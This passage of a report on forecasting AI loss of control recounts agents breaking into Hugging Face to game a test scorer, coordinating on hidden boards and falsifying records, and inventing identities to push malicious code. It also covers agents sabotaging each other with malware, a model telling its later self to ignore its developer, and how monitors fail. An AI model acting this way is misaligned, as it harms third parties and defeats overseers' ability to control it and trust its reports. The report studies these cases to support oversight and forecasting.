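A hidden deployment would have been much harder to sustain than to start. Rein described 16 strategies that defeated the monitoring and 16 that failed, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. A hidden deployment has to avoid mistakes over many steps, and its logs, bills and credentials must all have a plausible explanation when someone checks. 80,000 Hours reports Rein's estimate that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within a few days, or weeks at most.

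These findings are fairly strong for the models and companies METR studied. But the claim about survival is a judgement, because METR did not let real agents start a deployment and then try to remove it. It was also a judgement about early 2026, when the companies were working hard to improve the skills METR found lacking, such as strategy and stealth.

### What the July incident changed

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, which supports METR's account of the motive. But they don't fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment very well, because OpenAI had launched every run itself, although it had not authorised their behaviour.

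Rein's estimate looks right about detection but too optimistic about the response. Agents posted the first message on OpenAI's earlier board on 12 May, and an internal team saw the board in use about two weeks later, which is within "weeks at most", though the estimate was for a different company. The team's observation did not stop the test. OpenAI investigated after an alert in late June but let the test continue. It investigated again on 5 July, took the package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but resumed testing two days later. METR's conclusion about survival assumed both an active investigation and a high-priority effort to shut the agents down, and OpenAI did not start shutting the test down for good until 19 July.

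Staff then shut the agents down quickly. By the next day they had blocked new test runs and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and by 23 July they had reported the whole model family shut down. The shutdown took ten days, counting the version they had overlooked. This fits METR's conclusion, but it was an easy test. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders, so the episode does not show how well they would have withstood an investigation they were trying to defeat.

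The companies and the models have both changed since. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is working on ways to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But newer models are far better at breaking into networks than the ones METR assessed. Forecasters should therefore treat the May conclusion as a finding about that spring's models. METR planned to repeat the exercise later in 2026.

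### A criterion for persistence

A forecasting question could resolve yes if a named party verifies that an AI system was still operating at least 30 days after someone entitled to stop it made a documented attempt to do so. Most of the work in writing such a question is defining its terms.

- The attempt needs a dated record of who did what, written before anyone knew the outcome. It has to be aimed at the system itself and not just at one website or tool it uses.
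- Operating means taking an action that required a working model. A stored file doesn't qualify, and neither do calls from an orphaned harness.
- The later system must be linked to the earlier one by private memory, credentials, funds or coordination.
- No person may have restarted it. If someone did, the case resembles Emotet and belongs in a separate question.

The 30 days should run from the first serious takedown attempt and should not restart with each new one. Otherwise, a system that defeated a new attempt every week would never reach the threshold, even though it would be the most worrying case. Thirty days is three times as long as OpenAI needed in July, so a slow but competent response would not result in a yes.

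The criterion can't detect a system that nobody has found, because nobody will have tried to stop it. It also depends on companies making real attempts to stop the systems they find. If a developer leaves an agent running to study it, or never records its efforts to remove it, the agent would be counted as not meeting the criterion, even if it could have survived a takedown.

None of the cases so far would meet it:

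| Attempt to stop | Later activity | Gap | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition blocks Conficker's command addresses, early 2009 | Nearly a million infected machines, 2014 | Over 5 years | Orphaned malware |
| Police seize Emotet's servers, January 2021 | New infections, November 2021 | 10 months | People rebuilt it |
| Moderator cleans up DSEwiki, 2 June 2026 | Agents' last edits, 2 July | 30 days | Aimed at pages, not agents |
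| OpenAI replaces its package store, 6 July 2026 | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 2 days | Too short, and new runs |
| OpenAI reports model family shut down, 23 July 2026 | Another version found, 29 July | 6 days | Too short, and probably overlooked |

Judged by timing alone, the German wiki case comes closest to persistence after a takedown. The wiki's moderator had the authority to delete the agents' pages but no means of stopping the agents. OpenAI had the means, but it has not described any attempt to stop them in early June. If its records do show an attempt, whether the case counts as persistence would depend on whether the same system made the edits of 1 and 2 July.

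## Goal pursuit and self-direction

The 30-day criterion doesn't show why a system survived. An AI agent might have evaded a takedown for reasons of its own, or because a criminal told it to keep running no matter what. Malware researchers never needed a metric for this difference, because worms and botnets have no aims of their own, though botnets serve their operators' aims.

AI agents can choose steps that nobody specified in advance, so their goals may not be clear from their code or from what the person who started them wanted. A forecasting question about loss of control can leave out the system's goals or require evidence of them.

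### Whether aims should matter

The case for judging behaviour alone goes like this:

1. A resolver can rule only on facts that outsiders can check.
2. Outsiders can check what a system did, but they will disagree about why.
3. A system that nobody can stop is dangerous whatever its aims.
4. So the criteria should mention only behaviour.

The claim that outsiders will disagree about motives has good support. On 26 May the agents on DSEwiki began signing some edits with an administrator's name, and they created an account whose name differed from the administrator's by a single look-alike letter. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the researchers who found the wiki as saying the agents did this for unknown reasons, although the researchers had the site's whole edit history and the behavior looks like deception.

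The case for requiring evidence of self-direction starts from what forecasters want to know:

1. People ask about loss of control because they want to know whether AI systems will act against the wishes of the people who run them.
2. A criminal's AI-driven worm does what the criminal wants.
3. Such a worm could therefore resolve a purely behavioural question without telling anyone what they had asked.
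4. So the criteria should require evidence that the system was self-directed.

This requirement could exclude serious cases. If investigators found an AI-driven worm on 100 servers and couldn't identify its author, a resolver who needed proof of self-direction would have to rule no. A developer could also describe almost any incident as an agent going too far in its assigned task, which would be fair for most of the 2026 incidents. A program can also escape its author's control while pursuing a goal the author gave it, as the Morris worm did in 1988.

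A system also counts as self-directed if it uses means that its operators had ruled out. A resolver can check this by comparing the instructions with the logs, even if the system's aims are hidden, which is the premise of both arguments. According to METR, ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness. Breaking into Hugging Face plainly violated those instructions, whatever the agents' aim was.

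But operators don't always state in writing what agents must not do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July, with the agents connected to the open internet. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, so on a strict reading the deception wasn't prohibited. It had left out that instruction because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed it.

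Question writers can close this gap by treating breaking into a third party's computers, or deceiving people outside the exercise, as ruled out by default unless the operator had authorised it. It also helps to ask separately whether anyone could stop the system and whether it was self-directed. For a criminal's worm, the first question could then resolve yes and the second no.

### Capability and propensity

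Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it a task. Propensity is how often it does something without being asked. A forecast of self-replication needs both:

expected cases = runs × share that attempt it × share of attempts that succeed

Air and colleagues cite a rise in replication scores from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts at replication. Both findings come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The scores cover 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, and AISI warns that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

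Observing no attempts doesn't show that the rate is zero. In a similar case, AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for models reasoning about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and found none. If a behaviour occurs independently in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is 0.11% for 2,700 runs. A developer whose agents complete a million runs a day could therefore have about 1,100 cases daily without contradicting such a finding. The true number could be higher, since the search could detect only what models wrote down.

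Newer research, including the October 2026 tests by Zhou and Freeman, has mostly measured capability. No comparable figure exists for how often models try to replicate unprompted, but AISI's July exercise measured the rate of unsanctioned actions in general. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

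These rates are high partly because AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, and because a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the assigned task, and it can't yet say how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. The behaviour it highlights includes fake identities and planted code, but no attempt by a model to copy itself.

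### What the Hugging Face attackers were after

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI motives because METR could read what the agents wrote as they worked. The investigators took 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, and had AI models label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
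| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling models had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer, the program that grades the test automatically, for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. That split is less firm than it looks, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both reasons and METR found the two hard to separate.

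The agents' earlier behaviour is better evidence. Within hours of starting their message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They didn't submit these answers because they had read the test's research paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. By 11 July they therefore had little reason to steal answers and a strong reason to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could establish, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

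The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would manipulate a real person. But such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

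### How far to trust written reasoning

METR didn't have time to check the labels behind the table. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced them, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They worry that this made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

The sample may also be unrepresentative because all 100 agents joined just after others had found a way into Hugging Face's files. The search for Hugging Face logins had begun two days earlier, when the agent that started the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. That agent's reasons may have differed from those of agents that joined once the attack was succeeding.

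Even an accurate summary of a model's reasoning might not give the real cause of an action, because the model can write down a justification and omit other influences. Asking the model afterwards is even less reliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Written reasoning may also be becoming less reliable evidence. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in new models.

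There is some reason to trust the July transcripts, because the agents that falsified records of their actions showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning. But agents that expected a human investigation might write more carefully.

### Cotra's reading and the word "rogue"

According to Techdirt's article, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had assumed that the agents aimed to steal the answer keys. She was more alarmed to find that they had kept up ambitious projects for longer than any one agent's run, and that some had risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the test-cheating of early 2026 to an AI takeover. She argues that another jump of that size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company. In late August she expected leading models to be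 capable of that within six months.

Anderson (2026), of the Cooperative AI Foundation, offers a somewhat different reading in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishing goals that a model pursues in every situation from goals that arise in a particular one, such as getting a high score on an impossible test. The July agents had situational goals, and as a group they stuck to their unambitious aim. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from other agents was an important reason they deferred to the group, so their deference doesn't necessarily mean that they had acquired a new goal.

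Anderson doesn't find this reassuring. Copies of one model tend to react alike, so a situation that makes one misbehave may make hundreds misbehave at once. Evidence that a model has no constant hidden goal would not rule that out. Anderson and Cotra disagree mainly about how much further the agents' aims will grow. Anderson expects groups of agents to become more ambitious, because agents with bigger aims need more help, but considers the July evidence mixed.

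In Techdirt, Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides the important issues, though Moody is worried about the incidents themselves. The objection is sound advice for people who write questions, because "rogue" suggests that a loyal agent decided to rebel, and nobody could confirm that from a log.

We need to describe purposeful behaviour, whatever words we use. People say that a chess program is trying to protect its queen because this predicts its moves, without having to assume that it feels anything. Similarly, saying that the agents were trying to learn about the scorer explains why hundreds of them dropped other projects when a way into Hugging Face appeared, and why a leading coordinator lost interest when the break-in revealed nothing about the test.

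### Agents with conflicting tasks

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that AI agents can produce malware without being asked to and without having an unusual aim. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same server software to rewrite, each in a different programming language. The copies worked on a shared machine and didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials for each model.

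Each agent was only trying to finish an ordinary job that a person had given it. But with every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the sabotage as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

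A forecasting question about whether an AI agent would create self-replicating malware without being instructed to could have resolved yes because of an exercise on Anthropic's own machines. An infection count would have been uninformative because the agents already had access to the shared machine. Only the malware replicated, not the models, so the exercise does not affect AISI's finding about spontaneous replication.

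Most trials with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its trials, though sometimes only after one agent locked out the rest and then backed down. In many of the successful trials, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

The same model took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise. AISI had set it a hacking task and turned off some safeguards, whereas Anthropic had given it a programming job and let it negotiate with rivals. Propensity depends on the situation as well as the model, so forecasters shouldn't apply a rate from one test to another.

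Some of the truces were self-directed. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents held a contest to see which version of the software performed best, and the losers abandoned the jobs their users had given them, though no user had agreed to this. It would be odd to call this a loss of control, since a person could have stopped the agents at any time. Evidence of self-direction therefore shouldn't be enough by itself to settle whether control was lost.

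### Signs of a sustained aim

Four kinds of behaviour would suggest that a system is pursuing an aim over time, and none requires reading its reasoning:

- It resumes the same work after someone interrupts it or removes its access.
- It spends money or computing budget on keeping itself running.
- It carries on after receiving a clear order to stop from someone entitled to give one.
- It keeps working towards one end while changing its means.

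Each sign is evidence of goal pursuit only if nobody programmed the response in advance. Conficker's bots were programmed to try new web addresses every day, and an ordinary server may be set to restart after a crash or charge its rent to a stored card. A change of method is the hardest sign to explain as advance programming, provided that the new method appears in neither the code nor the instructions.

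| Sign | Hugging Face attackers | AISI's test agents | Anthropic's conflicting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming | Partly: they backed up notes against resets, but some just waited when locked out | Partly: one considered a new identity after a public challenge | Yes, against each other |
| Spending to keep running | No: some gave up their own runs | None reported | Not tested |
| Refusing a stop order | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
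| Changing means | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A question shouldn't use self-preservation as the test for whether a system has an aim, because some of the July agents were willing to give up their runs for one. Agents that thought they had already spoiled their own chances volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, so that others would learn from the result. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". These agents didn't try to survive, but the project they served continued after they were gone. If shared memory or coordination links several agents, a resolver should look for signs of an aim in the group as well as in its members.

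Repeated takedowns can also make the signs more common without any agent becoming more persistent. Anderson points out that removing groups of agents favours those with the most persistent goals. Suppose ten groups have an 80% chance of resuming after a shutdown and another 90 have a 10% chance. After one round of shutdowns, about eight persistent groups and nine others remain, so the persistent share rises from 10% to 47%. After a second round, it reaches 88%.

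The larger weakness is that these signs don't show whose aim the system is pursuing. A criminal could tell an AI-driven worm to resume after every takedown, pay for its own servers, ignore orders from the police and try new methods when old ones fail. A self-directed system would differ only in refusing to obey the criminal, and criminals rarely report that. A resolver would also need the original instructions, which investigators may recover from a seized machine or a model provider's logs.

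Developers can test refusal to stop more easily than criminals can, because they can order their own agents to stop at random moments during real work and record whether they do. If an agent stopped promptly in all of 300 trials, its refusal rate under those conditions would probably be below 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the sandbagging search. None of the three 2026 cases includes such a trial.

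## Observables for questions about loss of control

Developers can run tests on their own agents, but a forecasting question about the wider world must rely on records that companies and victims already keep. Six observables seem worth using because each is relevant to control and leaves evidence that someone other than the AI system holds.

| Observable | Who holds the record | How a third party could check | False positive | Miss |
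|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation outside authorised control | Developer or cloud company | Compare approved runs with what was running | An approved run that nobody listed | A copy of a public model on a rented server |
| Duration after a stop attempt | Whoever gave the order, and the system's host | Match the dated order with a later action that needed a model | An orphaned harness, or a restart by a person | A system that nobody has tried to stop |
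| Independence from human money and orders | Payment firm, cloud company, model provider | Trace the income and look for human logins | An owner who rarely logs in but could close the account | An uncontrolled system living on a gift |
| Compute held | Cloud company, owners of hacked machines | Inspect bills or machines | A large authorised deployment | A capable agent on one GPU |
| Reach into outside systems | Victims | Ask each owner about permission and read the logs | A security test that the owner had ordered | A system that only rents |
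| Signs of a sustained aim | Developer or model provider | Compare instructions with actions | Persistence that a person programmed | A system that waits quietly |

Operation outside authorised control comes closest to what people mean by loss of control, but outsiders can seldom confirm it. If an unauthorised agent runs in a developer's data centre, the developer holds both the list of approved runs and the logs. An auditor could pick GPUs at random and ask the company what each one is running. Such spot checks can find a large hidden deployment but will usually miss a small one. Suppose the company has 100,000 GPUs and the agent uses ten. A check of 1,000 GPUs has about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten (1 − 0.99^10). If the agent used 500 GPUs, the chance would be over 99%.

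Cloud companies and payment firms are unlikely to publish a customer's records, but they might show them to an auditor who publishes only whether the records meet the criteria.

It is easier to confirm that agents reached outside systems, because victims have their own logs, but a question has to define what counts as reaching a system. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. The incident had at least five victims if a stolen login is enough, but possibly fewer if the agents must have run commands on the victim's machines.

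A question can require two record holders to confirm an event, which reduces false positives but misses more real cases. Suppose each holder wrongly confirms a false case 5% of the time and correctly confirms a real one 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will confirm a false case only 0.25% of the time and a real one only 36% of the time. The additional misses are acceptable for a claim that an AI system has survived for a month outside anyone's control, but not for a break-in that the victim has already documented.

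### How existing questions would resolve

Forecasting sites already host questions about AI systems that escape or copy themselves. Metaculus pools its users' probabilities, while Manifold's users bet play money.

The most carefully written question comes from a Metaculus series, and Manifold hosts a copy titled *AI Warning Signs*. The question resolves yes if an AI system "replicates itself onto 50 or more devices" before 2030. The copying must not depend on continued human control, at least one copy must have copied itself in turn, and at least ten devices must belong to someone other than the main victim. These rules exclude 50 dormant copies and the Toronto worm, whose 33 machines had one owner.

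A criminal's AI-driven worm would count toward the Manifold question as long as it needed no further signal from the criminal, so the market's 82% probability in April 2025 was not a forecast of self-directed escape. The number of devices is also a poor guide to the number of copies. The Anthropic researchers who ran a model on TV boxes needed 15 of them for one copy. Fifty such boxes would therefore meet the 50-device threshold with only three complete copies, while 49 copies on 49 GPU servers would fall short.

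The Manifold question *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* covers two very different events: a criminal's virus with a neural network inside it, and an AI that spreads to gain computing power or avoid shutdown. The answer is the year in which the question's author sees evidence that is "compelling (to me)". A commenter pointed out that the criteria don't account for a virus that queries a language model in the cloud, in which case the virus replicates but the model doesn't. The Toronto worm's main runs worked in much the same way.

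Leaving the ruling to one person is a bigger problem when the criteria are loose. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* stood at 89% in July 2025. A YES requires a leading AI to cause or attempt "significant harm" that nobody trained it to cause, but the author would count a chatbot that started telling people not to install security updates. The author may also base the ruling on private information, which no third party could check. Even under these criteria, people could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack counts. The harm was real, but the question concerns "spontaneously developing harmful goals", and the July agents were trying to pass a test.

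Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* uses a seemingly more objective threshold of more than $100 million in damages during 2026. Traders gave it 25% in May. A copy that paid for its own servers and harmed nobody would not qualify. An ordinary error might, because the definition includes any system that "operates in ways not intended by its developers". The question's background text mentions a chatbot's invented answer that erased $100 billion in shareholder value. Its notes are meant to exclude harmful output from a system working as designed, but a similar loss could still lead to a dispute over how to resolve the question.

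Other questions depend on what people told the system to do. *AI Warning Signs* also includes one on whether an AI will scam someone out of at least $500 without explicit instructions. A bank can confirm the loss, but only the operator or the model provider can confirm what the AI was told to do. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, which runs to 2045 and stood at 60%, also requires a government or international body to treat the breach as serious, so the resolver would have a public document to cite. But the system must also be "deployed", and it is unclear whether OpenAI's internal test would qualify.

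Some questions are about ability, so they could resolve yes without any escape. Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had a median of November 2026, from only two forecasters. Palisade's demonstration, in which a public model copied itself across four servers, might satisfy it. *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*, which closed in January 2026, depended on a "public claim" by Anthropic's chief executive or by one of three AI companies. Anyone can check whether a company has made a claim, but the company may have commercial reasons to make it or to stay silent.

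The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a group of AI sceptics and a group of people worried about AI. One was whether METR would find by 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried forecaster 25%. Ambiguous wording may explain part of the gap. A reader pointed out that avoiding shutdown could mean keeping spare copies at several cloud companies, or something much harder, such as getting into secured private clusters.

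The same exercise included a question on whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after the system had sought power. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes autonomous hacking. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model behind the July attack. OpenAI hasn't published the model's cost, but a model of that scale very probably cost more than $10 million, so there is a good case that the question should already resolve yes. That would be because the developer regained control. If the developer had never noticed its agents, the question would still be open.

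### What developers must report

Mandatory reports could supply evidence without waiting for a journalist or a victim to disclose an incident. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, and the definition covers model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. This would probably include the Hugging Face attack.

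The preamble to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) names loss of control as a concern, but its definition counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. The firm Goodwin (2025) quotes a similar condition for stolen weights. An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

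The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another category requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July agents falsified parts of their records, but mainly to fool a grader, so a lawyer could argue for or against applying this category to them.

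A resolver might not see a report even if a developer filed one. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state is due to publish only anonymised, combined information each year from 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, as Goodwin notes. Every three months, developers must also send the office an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Officials, but not forecasters, might learn of an unauthorised agent from these assessments.

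The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health or property, with other deadlines for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI signed the code, but that the wiki episode is not clearly either a breach or serious harm.

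The Hugging Face attack fits the description of a breach much better, but the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so it could have reported the attack on 25 July, two weeks after it began, and still met a five-day deadline. Such deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report what it knows, but they don't make it detect an incident sooner.

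OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's procedure for critical safety incidents, from detection to external reporting. But OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers who found the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported it immediately.

OpenAI published the disclosure framework it had promised on 16 September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misbehaviour by a model, and safety and alignment staff then assign it to one of three tracks:

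- OpenAI will report a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It will report a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- A larger investigation has no fixed deadline. This track will generally cover complex cases that involve third parties.

The framework favours disclosing even cases that may not matter much, which makes it broader than the legal duties. Staff who want to publish a case can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. But OpenAI adopted the framework voluntarily, decides which track applies, and can delay publishing details for legal or security reasons. Cases that reach other people's systems are the most relevant to loss of control, and they are also the most likely to have no disclosure deadline.

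The first six disclosures would be useful to a resolver. In one, OpenAI identified 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written instructions for its later self, including directions to ignore the developer's messages. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite orders to use only local files. Such reports show what a model did against its instructions but give little evidence about whether anyone could have stopped it. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before the disclosure.

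### Outside investigators

An independent investigation could check a developer's account, but so far developers have decided how far investigators can look. On 28 July 2026, the day before its staff first went to OpenAI, METR published proposals for investigating such incidents. It wanted independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases. The Decoder's summary of the access they would need can be compared with what METR got at OpenAI:

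| METR's proposal | Access in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5% of the activity |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI selected with keyword searches |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Study the training data and test the effect of removing parts of it | Out of scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the main model either. The investigators had no direct access to the company's infrastructure data, but OpenAI supplied more datasets when they asked and invited them back twice after a two-day first visit.

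OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. METR's private report to the company quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions during drafting and editing.

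For a resolver, the limits on scope matter more than the redactions. OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response. METR could therefore establish that hundreds of agents had attacked Hugging Face, but not when OpenAI's staff had tried to stop them or how well that had worked. To resolve a question about survival after a takedown, a resolver would have to rely on OpenAI's account, which CrowdStrike, a security firm advising OpenAI, helped to validate.

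METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Some readers were less impressed and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as transport accident investigators, required by law above some level of severity. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls for rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". Compulsory investigations would help forecasters by removing a bias in the evidence, since investigators who need an invitation may not get one in the worst cases.

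### Why no report does not mean no event

A question resolves yes only if an event happens and someone then detects and discloses it by the deadline:

chance of yes = chance of event × chance of timely detection and disclosure, given the event

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will survive for 30 days outside anyone's control next year. If that happens, there is an 80% chance that someone will notice, then a 70% chance that they will recognise it as an uncontrolled AI system, and then a 70% chance that the evidence will be public before the question resolves. Multiplying these three chances gives about 40%, so the forecaster should put the chance that the question resolves yes at 20% × 40%, or about 8%.

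A resolver can also answer yes when no event has occurred. If the chance of that error is 1% in such cases, it adds 0.8 percentage points (80% × 1%), for a total of 8.8%.

The adjustment also affects what people should conclude afterwards. Ignoring false positives, there is a 12% chance that the event happens but the question doesn't resolve yes, and an 80% chance that the event doesn't happen. If the year ends without a yes, the forecaster's estimate that the event happened should fall only from 20% to 12 / 92, or about 13%.

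Two people can also agree on 8% while disagreeing about the estimates behind it. One may think the event has a 20% chance of happening and a 40% chance of being detected if it does, while the other puts those chances at 10% and 80%. Forecasting sites could ask for the two numbers separately, since a policymaker would want to know which one was low.

Disclosure delays make an event less likely to become public before a question's deadline, even if every event eventually becomes public. If an event is equally likely on any day of a one-year question and disclosure always takes L days, the share of events disclosed in time is (365 − L) / 365.

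| Case | From | To | Delay | Share disclosed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role, 21 July | 10 days | 97% |
| German wiki | First posts, 24 May | Researchers' report, 4 September | 103 days | 72% |
| Oldest of OpenAI's six cases | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months | About 8% |

These cases all came to light, so we can't learn from them about cases that never will. The delay is still the easiest part of the problem to fix, because a question can set one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. An extra year would have been enough for all three cases.

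### A model question

The following draft uses the six observables and tries to avoid the problems above. It covers events from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, and accepts evidence published by 31 December 2029. Each level resolves separately:

- Level 1, unauthorised reach: an AI system runs commands on computers belonging to at least two separate owners. Neither the owners nor the people operating the system have authorised this.
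- Level 2, survival: an AI system takes an action that needs a working model at least seven days after someone entitled to stop it made a documented attempt to do so.
- Level 3, independence: the system is still acting 30 days after that attempt. It has enough hardware to run its model, and it either pays for this hardware from its own income or has taken it without permission.

An AI system here means one or more agents whose next steps depend on a language model. The draft uses the same rules as the 30-day persistence criterion for stop attempts, restarts, links between agents and the count of days.

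The evidence has to meet four rules:

- A party that holds the relevant record must confirm each fact. This can be a developer, cloud company, payment firm, model provider or owner of an affected machine.
- For Levels 2 and 3, a second record holder or an independent investigator must also confirm that the system kept operating.
- News reports count if they name such a party or publish records that others can inspect. Statements by the AI system don't count.
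- An entry in an incident database is not enough. The entries in the OECD's monitor, for example, carry a notice that they don't represent the organisation's official views.

Each level can resolve as yes, not confirmed or unresolved. A level is "unresolved" if the public evidence for it is good, but one named party holds the evidence that would settle it and hasn't released it by the deadline. The site then cancels the forecasts on that level without scoring them. A level that is neither yes nor unresolved is called "not confirmed" because the event could still have happened unseen.

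The resolver also compares the system's original instructions with its actions and labels every yes answer as self-directed, person-directed or not established. The label doesn't affect the level, so a system can still reach Level 2 or 3 if investigators can't identify who released it.

### Five test cases

The results below assume that the question had been open at the time of each case.

| Case | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
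|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker after its operators left | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Toronto worm | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Hugging Face attack | Yes, self-directed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| German wiki agents | Not confirmed | Unresolved | Not confirmed |
| Imagined agent, if nobody notices it | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
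| Imagined agent, if its owner finds it | Not confirmed | Yes, self-directed | Yes, self-directed |

Conficker outlasted the attempts to stop it by years, but no language model chose its actions, so it doesn't meet the definition of an AI system. The Toronto worm doesn't count as a loss of control because the researchers owned all the machines and had authorised the attack. If a criminal released the same worm, it still wouldn't reach Level 1, because the person operating it would have wanted the break-ins. It would reach Level 2 if it was still attacking machines a week after police tried to shut it down, and would then be labelled person-directed.

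The Hugging Face attack reaches Level 1 because the agents ran commands on the company's machines and in a Modal customer's sandbox, and their instructions allowed neither. Whether it reaches Level 2 is less clear. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 19 July and found another version of the model still running on 29 July. But there is no sign that this version shared private notes, credentials or work with the attackers, and being a related model isn't enough to make it the same system.

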